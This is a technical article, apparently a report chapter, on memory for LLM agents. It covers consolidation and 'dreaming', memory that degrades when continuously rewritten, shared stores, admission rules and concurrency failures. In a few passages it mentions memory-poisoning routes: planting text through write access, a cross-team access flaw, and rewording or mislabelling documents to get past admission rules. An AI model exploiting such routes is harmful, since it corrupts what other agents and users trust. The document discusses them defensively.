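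An agent that runs its own searches can choose a better query and a better time to search. A search for "What was last month's revenue?" may miss a note about units because the two have little in common, but a search for "orders.amount" just before adding up that column will find it. However, the agent has to decide to search. GLM searched or read its store on only 43 of the 154 returns for which it had an entry. Qwen opened a saved program in 7 of its last 50 puzzles when only GLM had received expert guidance, and in 30 when Qwen's own instructions also told it where to look. Lorica recommends keeping in view a small index that points to the detailed records. For the sales agent, one line would be enough: "Before using a column, check its units in columns.md."

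## What happens when memory is summarised and rewritten

A memory store needs upkeep as well as a good index. The sales agent's note about cents dropped out of its search results because nobody removed the old monthly totals. Many systems leave this upkeep to a language model, which merges, summarises or rewrites stored experience into fewer, more general entries, a process called consolidation.

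Without summarising and rewriting, a memory store fills up with duplicates and can grow too large for the harness to load. Contradictions can do more harm. If the company converts its table to dollars and the agent adds a new note without deleting the old one, a later session may read either one. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 once facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

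Consolidation can also produce knowledge that no single entry contains. Suppose the sales agent has separate notes that the amount, discount and shipping columns of the orders table are in cents. A model could merge them into "All money columns in orders are in cents." The new note is shorter and also covers the tax column. The agent has never checked that column, so the note is only a reasonable guess about it.

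### Two ways to consolidate

Some systems update the store after every task. A model reads the current store and the newest trajectory, then writes a revised store over the old one:

sₙ₊₁ = C(sₙ, eₙ)

Here s is the store, e is the latest experience and C is the consolidating model. What the agent learned from its first task, e₁, goes through ten rewrites to reach s₁₁, and the model had access to e₁ itself only during the first. If a rewrite drops a detail, later ones cannot restore it unless the agent comes across it again. The same thing can happen when successive agents write notes from their predecessors' notes.

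The other design rewrites memory while the agent is idle. Researchers at the AI company Letta and at UC Berkeley proposed using idle time to reorganise a model's context, which they called sleep-time compute, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's memory research. Anthropic applies the idea to memory and calls it dreaming.

Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation describes a job, called a dream, that reads one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across sessions. It writes the result to a new store, which a developer can compare with the original and discard. A dream takes from minutes to a few hours, and its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the transcripts. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces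 “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* reports that developers can apply the changes automatically or review them first.

| | Update after every task | Dream between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Current store and newest trajectory | Current store and up to 100 transcripts |
| Writes | Over the old entries | To a new store |
| Leaves for later checking | Often only the rewritten entries | The old store and the transcripts |

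Dreaming can also move the most useful notes into a short text that the harness loads at the start of every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads at most 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file this way. The agent then has those notes without searching for them, but if one is wrong, every later session loads the error too.

### Memory that gets worse with use

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model keeps updating a memory store. The main tests covered four published methods, including ACE and Agent Workflow Memory. The tasks included household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and using everyday apps (AppWorld).

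They also built ARC-AGI Stream, a series of grid puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from examples and write a program that applies it. Each rule combines one of six ways of selecting objects, such as taking the largest, with one of seven changes, such as recolouring them. They therefore knew which puzzles belonged together and could see when a model merged lessons that did not belong together.

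To isolate the effect of rewriting, one experiment presented the same trajectories in different ways. In one-pass consolidation, the model read all of them at once. In streaming, it read them in batches and updated the memory store after each batch. On ALFWorld, agents scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower with the streamed memory than with the one-pass memory.

Streaming often helped at first. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked around step 20 and then declined, sometimes below the level without memory. On WebShop, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 with workflows from 8 examples but only 0.20 with workflows from 128, no better than without memory.

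GPT-5.4 had solved 19 puzzles without memory. It then consolidated the same puzzles into memory round by round, with the correct solutions available at every update. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19, or about 53%. When it instead consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it still solved at least 18.

That drop probably overstates the harm. GPT-5.4 does not solve every puzzle reliably, so a set chosen from its successes starts at 100% partly by luck. In ten repeat runs on the 19 puzzles, it averaged 55.8% with streamed memory and 70.0% with one-pass memory, a gap of 14 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested a wider set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. On that set, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of streaming and 38.5% after ten. The loss after one round is within the normal variation between runs, but the loss after ten is nearly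 four times that variation.

More capable agents had the same problem. The researchers gave four models full freedom to inspect, revise and delete their own memory, using a coding harness called OpenCode, and tested them on 50 puzzles at intervals:

| Model | No memory | Best score | Step at best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
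| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

Each puzzle is worth two points, so GPT-5.5 at its best solved only one more puzzle than it had without memory. Measuring the later fall from the best of several scores also exaggerates it. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without memory, so its notes helped, though it would have scored higher if it had stopped revising them after 64 steps.

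Zhang and colleagues tested whether long prompts could explain the loss of accuracy. Filling the prompt with up to about 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points, far less than consolidation did. They also tried automatic prompt optimisation, which raised accuracy after ten rounds of streaming from 47.9% to 66.3%. But the gain came from instructions to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

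### How a true note becomes a false one

The researchers found three kinds of mistake in the rewritten memories. A model may group experiences that do not belong together, drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fit a lesson too closely to the few cases it has seen. Suppose the sales database has a second table, "refunds", which also has an "amount" column, but in dollars.

| Mistake | What the model does | Rewritten note | Later error |
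|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong grouping | Merges notes on orders and refunds because both concern an "amount" column | "Amount columns are in cents." | Reports refunds a hundred times too small |
| Lost conditions | Shortens "Divide totals from orders.amount by 100" | "Divide totals by 100." | Divides the number of orders by 100 |
| Narrow experience | Rewrites the note after a long run of questions about monthly revenue | "For monthly revenue, add up orders.amount and divide by 100." | Forgets to divide when someone asks for the average order |

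On the grid puzzles, the model could group its experiences correctly if it had time. When it was free to keep raw puzzles and solutions, its store covered all six puzzle types only after 71 steps and 568 examples. It regularly merged lessons from different types when it had to consolidate after every eight examples.

Batches that mixed different tasks also produced worse memories than batches of a single kind of task. Mixing tasks helps when training a network, because the network can settle on weights that fit both. But when a model writes one summary of two tasks, it may produce a rule that is true of neither.

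On ALFWorld, lessons about moving an object had lost the conditions for when they applied, so they misled the agent on tasks that required cleaning the object first. On ScienceWorld, the researchers compared a store that consolidated all the tasks so far with stores built separately for each task. After 15 tasks, the combined store was 203 points behind the separate ones. According to a model's labels, over-general entries built up about five times as fast in the combined store, and useless entries about 20 times as fast.

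In a test of narrow experience, the model repeatedly received puzzles of a single type. It kept solving exact repeats but failed simple variations.

A single bad memory entry can lower an agent's score. In a WebShop memory, one workflow made the agent keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something, and deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

### Which part of the update does the damage?

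Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory after every puzzle. They measured its accuracy after 400 updates. Without memory, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6%.

| What each update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
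| Keep the correct solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Deleting lessons helped, so removal alone does not cause the harm. Accuracy was about 21 points higher when the model could delete lessons but not edit them than when it could rewrite them. Hiding earlier lessons also helped because the model could not build on its own mistakes, but it could not spot duplicates either. With eight puzzles per update, the store with hidden lessons held nearly five times as many entries as the one with visible lessons, and it eventually overflowed the context window.

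Even the best set of lessons did worse than the solutions they came from, which suggests that the model lost something when it first summarised those solutions. Zhang and colleagues give error ranges only for the top and bottom figures in the table, so the order of the rest is less certain.

In another test, the agent could respond to each new experience by keeping the puzzle and its solution, deleting an entry, or combining several entries into a lesson. It mostly kept the puzzles and solutions. These raw examples accounted for nearly all of its improvement. When it could read only its lessons, it did no better than with no memory.

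The benefit of letting the model choose is less clear. The paper's abstract reports that agents that could choose were twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate. But over ten repeat runs, the agents that could choose did better when each update covered one puzzle and worse when it covered 8 or 32. Larger batches helped more consistently than choice did. Forced consolidation reached 59.0% with 32 puzzles at a time, compared with 43.2% with one.

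Keeping the original experience worked well on other tasks too. With no memory, GPT-5.4 mini completed about 52% of a set of ALFWorld tasks. It completed 91% with a log of earlier attempts, 75% with ACE and 69% with Agent Workflow Memory. The researchers had shortened each attempt in the log but had not merged any. Logs did worse than ACE in some cases, such as on AppWorld, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with logs.

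Logs cannot grow forever, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and old ones are hard to combine into new skills. The solutions to their puzzles were also unusually safe to store because they never became wrong. By contrast, a log from before the company converted its table to dollars would still support the old answer, even though that answer is now wrong.

### Correcting a note from the session log

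In November 2026, Anthropic published more encouraging results for dreaming. In one experiment, dreaming corrected a false note about the game Pokémon Red. To reach Cerulean City, a player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with an entrance in the west and an exit in the east. Near the entrance, a one-way ledge drops the player back onto the road they arrived on.

Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their Pokémon, as its landmark, but recorded the building as east of Mt. Moon when it was on the western side. As 机器之心 recounts, Claude left the building, noted that it had finished Mt. Moon, and fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so it concluded that it had walked too far west, without questioning its note.

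With the false note still in memory, Claude fell off the ledge three times, went back to the previous city and never reached Cerulean City. The researchers also ran a dream on the same folder, in which the model compared its notes with the word-for-word session log and corrected the mistake. Claude then returned directly to the cave and reached Cerulean City in a little under 2,000 steps, according to Qubit.

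One example of each run can't show how often dreaming will catch a mistake, and the researchers used it on a folder they already knew contained a mistake. However, the log was essential. If the model had only tidied the notes, it might have had no reason to doubt the building's location. It might have merged the false location with others and made it look better supported.

### Building a wiki from documents

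Anthropic also used dreaming to organise about 350,000 internal files, or roughly 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had acquired in May. Over 128 successive sessions, agents running Claude Opus 5 turned the files into a wiki of linked pages on different subjects. They explored files, wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original documents.

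The researchers then asked 25 questions and measured the share of grading criteria that the answers met. When Claude could read only the wiki, its score rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after 128. Much of this improvement probably came from covering more documents, because two sessions were only enough to read a tiny part of the collection. The result therefore doesn't show that rewriting the same page 128 times would improve it.

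The finished wiki was still less useful on its own than the documents. Claude scored 53% with a search tool and no wiki, and 61% with both. Using both also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. Some accounts, including one by the Chinese technology site IT之家, report only that the score for the wiki and search together rose from 54% to 61%. Readers could easily mistake this for a comparison with search alone, but the 54% was the score with search and an early version of the wiki, which had added almost nothing at that stage.

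A wiki beat search on the company-merger questions, but wikis did not always do so. On another legal task, search could often find an answer in a single file, and the wiki brought no clear benefit. In a third case, the agents turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 203-kilobyte wiki, so they did not shorten the material.

One of Anthropic's wikis had problems similar to those that Zhang and colleagues found. Several agents wrote to a shared table of contract terms, overwrote one another's entries and left out some terms. A legal briefing based on this wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts, or 72%. Claude then reviewed the failures and changed the wiki-building instructions so that each contract got its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word. Coverage rose when the same task was repeated, but the changes were based on failures in that task, so they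 might help less on other contracts.

### Why the findings differ

In both sets of experiments, condensed memory alone did worse than the original material, at least on the puzzles and the Stainless documents. Adding the condensed version to the original helped in Anthropic's test. In the puzzle experiment where the model chose what to keep, using lessons with the raw examples scored a few points higher than using the raw examples alone. A summary seems to work better as a guide to the original material than as a replacement for it.

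The main difference is the evidence the model could see while rewriting. On the 19 puzzles, correct solutions were available throughout, but each update concerned one new puzzle, while the model was revising lessons from others. It could easily change a lesson to suit the new puzzle without checking whether the lesson still fitted the old ones. In the Pokémon experiment, the model could compare the note with the log of the events behind it during the dream. Access to raw records therefore helps only if they include the evidence for the entry the model is changing.

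Specific facts are easier to check against records than general rules. A session log can show where a building stands, and an invoice can show whether one amount is in cents. A rule for a whole family of puzzles may fit every recorded case and fail on the next. Likewise, invoices for past orders could support the rule "All money columns in orders are in cents", but they wouldn't show whether a tax column added next month will also be in cents.

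Batch size may explain some of the difference too. A dream can compare up to 100 sessions, and in the puzzle experiments, memory held up better when the model consolidated more experience at once. Model strength is a less convincing explanation. Claude Opus 5 may be better at consolidation than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also declined from their peaks when they managed their own memory. Neither group tested Anthropic's dreaming on hundreds of updates to the same puzzle memory, which would be the most direct comparison.

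Dreaming could still have the same problem over a longer period. If a store is built from 1,000 sessions, any batch of 100 transcripts will lack the evidence for some of its notes. A dream that reads only the most recent sessions can check older notes against later events but not against the events they came from. Deleting old transcripts, perhaps to protect customers' privacy, would make it impossible to check those notes against their original evidence.

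A developer can reduce this risk by having the agent record where each note came from. In Anthropic's tests on database questions, most of Claude Opus 5's entries included a rule and the evidence for it. The sales agent could write "orders.amount is in cents; checked against the invoice for order 1043 in the March revenue session." A later dream could then include that session in its batch, or at least keep the note's wording unchanged if the transcript no longer exists.

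## How many agents share one memory

When several agents share a memory store, one agent's discoveries and mistakes can reach all the others. The store therefore needs rules about who can read it, who can write to it and how much evidence a new entry needs.

### Fifty agents and one rule

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each has a 2% chance per day of discovering a particular useful rule. If they make their discoveries independently, the chance that at least one finds it on a given day is

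1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

An agent working alone would take 50 days on average to learn the rule, while 50 agents sharing a memory would all have it after an average of about a day and a half.

If each agent also has a 0.2% chance per day of writing a particular false rule, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰, or about 10%. The false rule then reaches all 50 agents. The table gives the chance that any one agent has each rule if nobody deletes entries.

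| | Useful rule, day 1 | False rule, day 1 | Useful rule, day 30 | False rule, day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memories | 2% | 0.2% | 45% | 6% |
| One shared memory | 64% | 10% | almost 100% | 95% |

Sharing one memory spreads the useful rule sooner, but it later spreads the false one too. After a month, the agents almost certainly have both, even though each agent was ten times as likely to find the useful one.

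These rates are invented, and real agents are less independent than the calculation assumes. Fifty agents running on the same frozen model and reading the same documents tend to notice and miss the same things. If they all succeeded or failed together, adding agents would not raise the 2%.

A true rule may also be useful to only some of the agents. A note about cents would mislead an agent whose database is in dollars. *MemCo* (2026) makes the general point that the value of shared experience depends on the receiving agent's environment. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that sharing between users helped most when a user's own memory had nothing relevant, but larger pools did not always help. Its system shares general guidance but takes preferences only from the user it is serving. Experience can also carry over between different kinds of agent. *EpiCon* reports that adding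 lessons from a second harness improved the first harness's later work.

### Scopes, permissions and versions

Designers limit how far an entry can spread by giving it a scope. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes entries for one agent, a team and a whole organisation, plus entries restricted by a special policy. In its design, each write records the agent, content, scope, time and origin.

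Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's platform for hosted agents, lets developers create scopes with separate memory stores. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of up to 10,000 text files that appears as a folder in the agent's workspace. A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session and make each one read-only or read-write. The sales company could use three:

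| Store | Who can read it | Who can write to it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | All agents | The data team | "orders.amount is in cents." |
| Finance | Finance agents | Finance agents | "Finance wants revenue figures by the fifth." |
| Sales agent | The sales agent | The sales agent | "The April total still needs checking." |

The file system enforces these permissions, so an agent cannot write to a read-only store even if a malicious web page leads it to try. But stores are read-write by default, and Anthropic warned in an earlier version of the documentation that an attacker could use this write access to plant text that agents would trust in later sessions.

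Every change creates a new version that records which session made it. The service keeps versions for at least 30 days. A developer can undo a bad edit by copying back an earlier version, but this does not correct what other agents have already done or written because of the edit. The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that shared-memory systems typically have no way to trace what was derived from a withdrawn entry.

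The sales agent cannot add its own discovery to a read-only company store, so someone on the data team has to copy the note across. Until then, the other agents can repeat the mistake. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese company Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory that agents can write to. The announcement does not explain how Rakuten measured this or how much of the gain came from sharing memory.

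### A shared record of failed searches

Some systems use shared memory to coordinate agents on a single job. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents search the web to fill in tables. One agent plans the tables and assigns the gaps, and up to eight others work at the same time. They share four records: the tasks still to do, the evidence found, the cells already filled, and a Failure Memory of attempts that did not work.

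An entry in Failure Memory records the type of failure, a description that lets the system recognise it again, advice on what to do instead, the number of times it has happened and its most recent occurrence. If one agent finds that a government website blocks its requests, the system can warn the others before they waste searches on it. Each repeat strengthens the advice not to retry. This could backfire if the website was only down for an hour, because agents that follow the advice will never discover that it works again.

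Software between the search agents and the browser writes evidence into the shared record, which the agents cannot do themselves. The software extracts values from each page and accepts only those that belong in a table cell and have a supporting passage it can locate. If two sources disagree, it keeps both values, marks the conflict and selects one for the table, giving priority to the more directly sourced value. It also locks the records during each update so that no agent sees new evidence next to an outdated list of gaps.

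SearchOS scored 80.3 on WideSearch, a test of large-scale fact collection, while the best competing system scored 76.0. The score combines the share of entries that were correct with the share of required entries the system found. Each figure is the best of three runs. Zhang and colleagues did not test SearchOS without Failure Memory, so how much Failure Memory contributed to the improvement is unknown.

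### Leaks, delays and rejected corrections

Margalit and colleagues identify four ways a shared memory can fail and test each on MemClaw, a commercial memory service their group built.

| Failure | Example | Result in MemClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A support agent reads notes meant for finance | 44% of searches that should have found nothing returned the entry |
| Delayed updates | An agent uses an old address after another agent has changed it | New entries appeared on the first search, after a median of 0.83 seconds |
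| Lasting contradictions | "Cents" and "dollars" both stay in the store | The service replaced the older entry in all 90 cases where it had accepted both |
| Lost origins | Nobody can tell who wrote a note | The researchers could trace all 50 chains of four entries |

In the leakage test, 24 agents in four teams each searched for eight secrets. In a separate test, none of 80 searches by agents outside a team found its entries, so the leakage rate depends heavily on the test. A clearer flaw was that an agent that knew an entry's identifier could fetch it from another team. The service identified the agent but checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. The service's operators fixed this the next day, and all 36 new attempts failed.

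Updates appeared quickly because the service did its processing before confirming each write. The median write took 1.8 seconds, but under heavy load one write in a hundred took more than 19 seconds.

The service handled contradictions well once both entries were in the store, but it looked for them only after saving an entry, and it refused to save anything too similar to what it already held. "orders.amount is in cents" and "orders.amount is in dollars" differ by one word, so the service could reject a correction as a duplicate and keep the error. It rejected 206 of the 400 test writes. Some were duplicates, because the test reused similar wording, and Margalit and colleagues could not separate these from wrongly rejected corrections. They suggest checking for contradictions before rejecting similar entries.

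A system that accepts two conflicting entries still has to choose between them. In *LatticeMind* (2026), the entry with stronger evidence wins. If the evidence is equally strong, the newer entry wins, and a model decides only if neither rule settles the conflict. This works only if both entries are still in memory, and a summary may have dropped one. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) therefore plants conflicts and checks whether both entries survive at each stage of memory.

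### When agents write at the same time

Suppose a finance agent and a marketing agent both open the file that lists column units. The finance agent adds a line about refunds and saves the file. The marketing agent, still working from the old copy, adds a line about discounts and saves too. This erases the line about refunds, and neither agent gets an error. This is called a lost update. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

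Databases have had solutions to such problems for decades, but agents make them harder because a model may run for seconds or minutes between reading and writing. In March 2026, *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* noted that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by agents. Khan published a definition with machine-checked proofs in June, and *Always-On Agents* credits it as the first formal hierarchy of its kind.

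Khan divides an agent's operation into reading, generating and writing. The central failure, stale generation, occurs when agent A reads an item, agent B changes it, and A then writes something based on the old value:

A reads < B writes < A writes

where < means "happens before" and B's value differs from the one A read. In Khan's example, a booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the flight for the 14th.

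Khan also formalises three other failures:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal cascade | An agent's work stands after the system has withdrawn something it relied on | A revenue report stays in use after the system withdraws the total behind it |
| Effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended | An email announces a correction before the correction reaches the database |
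| Phantom tool | A tool disappears between planning and use | An agent calls a currency converter that an administrator has just removed |

The hierarchy has five levels. The lowest allows all four failures, the next prevents stale generation, and each higher level prevents one more. Khan acknowledges that the order of these protections is a practical choice.

One way to prevent stale generation is to lock every item an agent has read until that agent finishes, which makes other agents wait. Another is to let agents work freely, check before each write whether anything they read has changed, and start again if it has. In Khan's tests, locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking increased token use by about 8% on one task, with no clear increase on the others. Without protection, stale generation occurred in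 1% to 100% of sessions, depending on the task, but Khan designed the tasks at both extremes to produce those results.

If the agent has been working for an hour, starting again throws away a lot of work. *CoAgent* (2026) observes that most overlaps do not matter, for example when another agent adds a line to a log that the first agent only skimmed. It proposes letting the model decide whether a change affects its plan and, if so, repair only the affected part.

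Claude Managed Agents offers a simpler check through its programming interface. An update can include a fingerprint of the file as the agent read it, and the service rejects the update if the file has changed since. This prevents the lost update in the file of column units. An agent could still read that file, miss a later correction and save a wrong total in a different file, because the check covers only the file being updated.

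### Two agents, one source

A shared store may contain the same claim from several agents. Whether that makes the claim more likely to be true depends on where they got it. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time when asked whether a column is in cents or dollars, and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the source's answer is cents, the odds in favour of cents are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. A second source that is equally reliable and independent multiplies the odds by 9 again:

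9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or about 99%

Now suppose two agents read the same page of company documentation and both report that the column is in cents. Once the first agent has reported this, the second would report it too whether or not the page was right, so the second report multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 90%. The same applies to an agent that finds the first agent's note in shared memory and rephrases it. An agent that checks an invoice adds new evidence, though two agents on the same model might misread the invoice in the same way.

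In the 50-agent example, if the company admitted a rule only after two agents had found it independently, the chance of admitting the useful rule on a given day would fall from 64% to 26%, and the chance of admitting the false one would fall from 10% to about 0.5%. That could be a good trade. But if the false rule came from a page that many agents read, a second agent would soon confirm it, and requiring two agents would no longer protect against it.

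### Which claims should enter shared memory?

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested rules for deciding which claims to admit to a shared memory. In each live run, six agents worked for six rounds with a shared store. They received documents about invented people and events, read what was already in the store and proposed new claims, which a rule then admitted or held back. Finally, a model that could read only the shared store answered a question about the facts.

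Because the researchers had written the documents, they knew which claims were true and which documents were copies. They ran 100 set-ups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The rules included:

- Majority vote: admit a claim if a cited document supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
- Model as judge: ask a model whether to admit the claim.
- Two sources: require two supporting documents, counting near-identical texts as one.
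- Official source: require a recent document labelled as authoritative, with no contradiction.

The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the four models.

| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False final answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
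| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Official source | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The last column covers only cases with a true answer to find.

Majority voting did little to reduce false answers. Agents usually cited documents that supported their claims, so the vote had no opposing evidence to count. With Llama, voting blocked 89% of false claims, but the agents repeated them so often that a copy usually entered the shared memory, and a single copy was enough to cause a false answer.

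The two-source rule kept out most false claims but held back an even larger share of the true ones. Usually only one agent had seen the evidence for a discovery, so there was no second document to confirm it. Correct answers fell to 17%. This is a serious drawback for a shared memory, whose main benefit is that one agent's discovery can help all the others.

The official-source rule did best overall. It admitted fewer than half of the true claims, but these often included the one the final question needed. Compared with admitting everything, it lowered accuracy by 2 points with Qwen and 19 with Gemma. On questions that needed background facts from ordinary web pages, it produced no correct answers. The rule would also reject the sales agent's discovery about cents unless someone had labelled invoices as authoritative.

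A published defence, A-MemGuard, uses a model to check whether a claim is consistent with its cited documents and with similar entries in memory. In tests, it let nearly all the false claims through, rejecting 18% with Llama, 1% with Gemma and none with the other two models. The agents had accurately reported documents that were wrong, so there was no inconsistency to find. With Claude, the check held back about a third of the true claims.

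In further tests, the researchers gave one agent two documents that made the same claim and varied how the documents were related. Each pair in the table shows how often a rule admitted the claim when it was false and when it was true.

| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Independent document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 90% / 95% | 95% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Model as judge | 55% / 50% | 57% / 55% | 80% / 93% |
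| Two sources | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Official source | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |
| Two sources, all copies known | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

The two figures in each pair are usually close, so admission depended mainly on the form of a claim's second document rather than on whether the claim was true. Rewording a copy was enough to get past the two-source rule. The official-source rule rejected reworded copies only when they were labelled as ordinary web text. When the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as an official register, the final answer was false in 70% of cases.

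The last row relies on knowing which documents were copies, which no real system would know. Even then, the rule admitted 95% of false claims that had an independent second document. Knowing where claims came from prevents double counting, but two independent documents can both be wrong. Each model had only ten cases of each type, and some columns combine more models than others, so small differences mean little.

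In a test by Li and colleagues, copying between agents added few false entries to the shared memory. When Claude agents could not read the memory, the number of claims they proposed fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, so most of their claims had depended on reading it. Yet the number of false entries barely changed, from 28 to 27, because the false claims had originally come from the documents. The test admitted every claim, so it does not show whether repetition would help a false claim pass a rule based on the number of supporters.

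A better rule may be possible. On a separate set of 400 cases, built mostly from public fact-checking data, two simple trained classifiers chose the right action about 65% of the time, while the best hand-written rule was right 37% of the time. The classifiers had trained on similar cases and needed all the evidence at once, which a working team of agents would not have.

The researchers also did not test correction. Their store let agents contest, demote or replace entries, but none of the rules did so, and all 1,695 false entries stayed. In the 50-agent example, deleting the false rule a day after each appearance would reduce the share of time the agents have it to about 9%, or to about 40% if finding it took a week.

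## What is lost when a new agent inherits notes

Agents that share a store usually work at the same time, but sometimes one replaces another, perhaps because the first agent's context window is full or the company has switched to a newer model. In this handoff, the first agent leaves a note and its successor continues from there. The successor can lose things that the first agent saw but did not yet understand.

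Suppose the sales database stores website orders in cents and orders that staff enter by hand in dollars. The first agent checks order 1043 against its invoice and writes "orders.amount is in cents." It leaves out that the order came from the website, because nothing suggested that this mattered. Its successor checks order 2210, which staff entered by hand, finds the amount in dollars, and decides that the note is wrong. Comparing the two orders might reveal the rule, but neither agent has seen both.

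### Worlds with hidden rules

On real tasks, it is hard to tell whether an agent wrote a bad note because it never understood the task or because it explained the task badly. Liu (2026) avoided this problem in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* by building 56 small text-based worlds with known rules. An agent plays each world in "lives", repeatedly reading a screen of text, replying with a few short actions and seeing the result. A life ends when the agent runs out of moves, breaks a fatal rule or reaches the goal. Five marks on the screen show its progress, so each life scores from 0 to 5.

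One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the settings that the dials need. The first button starts a timed operation and the second completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one other move in between. If the agent does not complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. The agent has to complete the operation four times to win. The screen shows none of these rules, and the agent does not know the goal.

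Each world comes in 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, so copying the moves that won last time almost never works, and a note has to state a rule to be useful.

For every world, a designer's note states all the rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model used to screen the worlds, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and in 0.6% without it. If an agent with a poor note fails, the likely reason is therefore missing knowledge.

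### One agent against a chain of eight

Liu compared six conditions. In four of them, agents played eight lives of the same world, one after another:

| Condition | What the player receives | What the writer of a note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo (S) | Nothing | No note |
| Relay (R) | A note of up to 300 characters | The previous note and its own life |
| Compaction relay (C) | A note of up to 300 characters | The same, plus the full record of all earlier lives |
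| Record relay (F) | The full record of all earlier lives | No note |
| Memory (M) | Its own conversation from all earlier lives | No note |
| Oracle (O) | The designer's note | No note |

The three relays use a new agent for each life, while Memory keeps the same agent. A record contains the screens and actions but not the agent's reasoning. For the eight-life conditions, the scores below are averages over lives 5 to 8, after the agents had time to learn.

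| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share of learning lost | Lives with memory that match eight generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
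| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

The share lost, (M − R)/(M − S), is the fraction of a single agent's learning from its history that the chain does not achieve. For GPT-6.1 Sol it is 0.64/2.45, or 26%. The chains learned, and their scores were still rising in the eighth life. But for four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did only about as well as a single agent in its fourth life, so half of the experience was wasted.

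The loss was greatest in worlds that a model could only just work out. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in the 13 worlds that its Memory agent solved within two lives, and 1.01 marks in the 23 that it solved after the fourth life or never. The weaker models had little to lose in the worlds where the two strongest lost most, because they had learned little there. They lost more in worlds that the strongest models solved easily. A better model may therefore lose little when it passes on notes about today's tasks, but still lose marks on harder ones.

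### Where the loss comes from

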